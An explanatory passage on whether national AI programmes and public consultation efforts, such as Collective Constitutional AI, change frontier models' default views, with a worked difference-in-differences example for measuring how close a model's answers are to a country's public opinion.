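Other frontier companies have helped national programmes. Microsoft supports Latam-GPT with cloud credits, and Singapore's developers work with both Google and Microsoft. These arrangements support the national models, and would change Gemini only if Google also used local data or tests from Singapore when training it.

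Public consultation can change a company's own model more directly. Anthropic tried this when it helped develop Collective Constitutional AI, and the resulting model showed less bias. But the people consulted were Americans, so the experiment can't show how a frontier model would behave if Jordanians or Koreans had written its principles. OpenAI considers what its staff hear from people around the world when it revises the Model Spec, but those people have no vote on the result.

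When a company makes a separate version of its model for one country, researchers can measure the effect fairly easily. They could ask the Estonian ChatGPT and the global one the same questions on the same day, and have Estonians judge the answers without knowing which version gave them.

It is harder to tell whether a national model has changed the version that everyone uses, because frontier models change every few months anyway. One method is to compare a country that has a national model with a similar country that doesn't:

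effect = (*d*_after − *d*_before) for country A − (*d*_after − *d*_before) for country B

Here *d* is the distance between the frontier model's default answers and the opinions of the country's public, measured before and after country A launched its own model. Suppose the distance falls from 0.35 to 0.27 in country A and from 0.34 to 0.28 in country B. The effect is −0.08 − (−0.06) = −0.02, so three-quarters of country A's improvement would have happened without a national model. Rewording the questions could easily change the distance by 0.02, so researchers would need to repeat the test with many versions of each question before attributing the rest to the national model.
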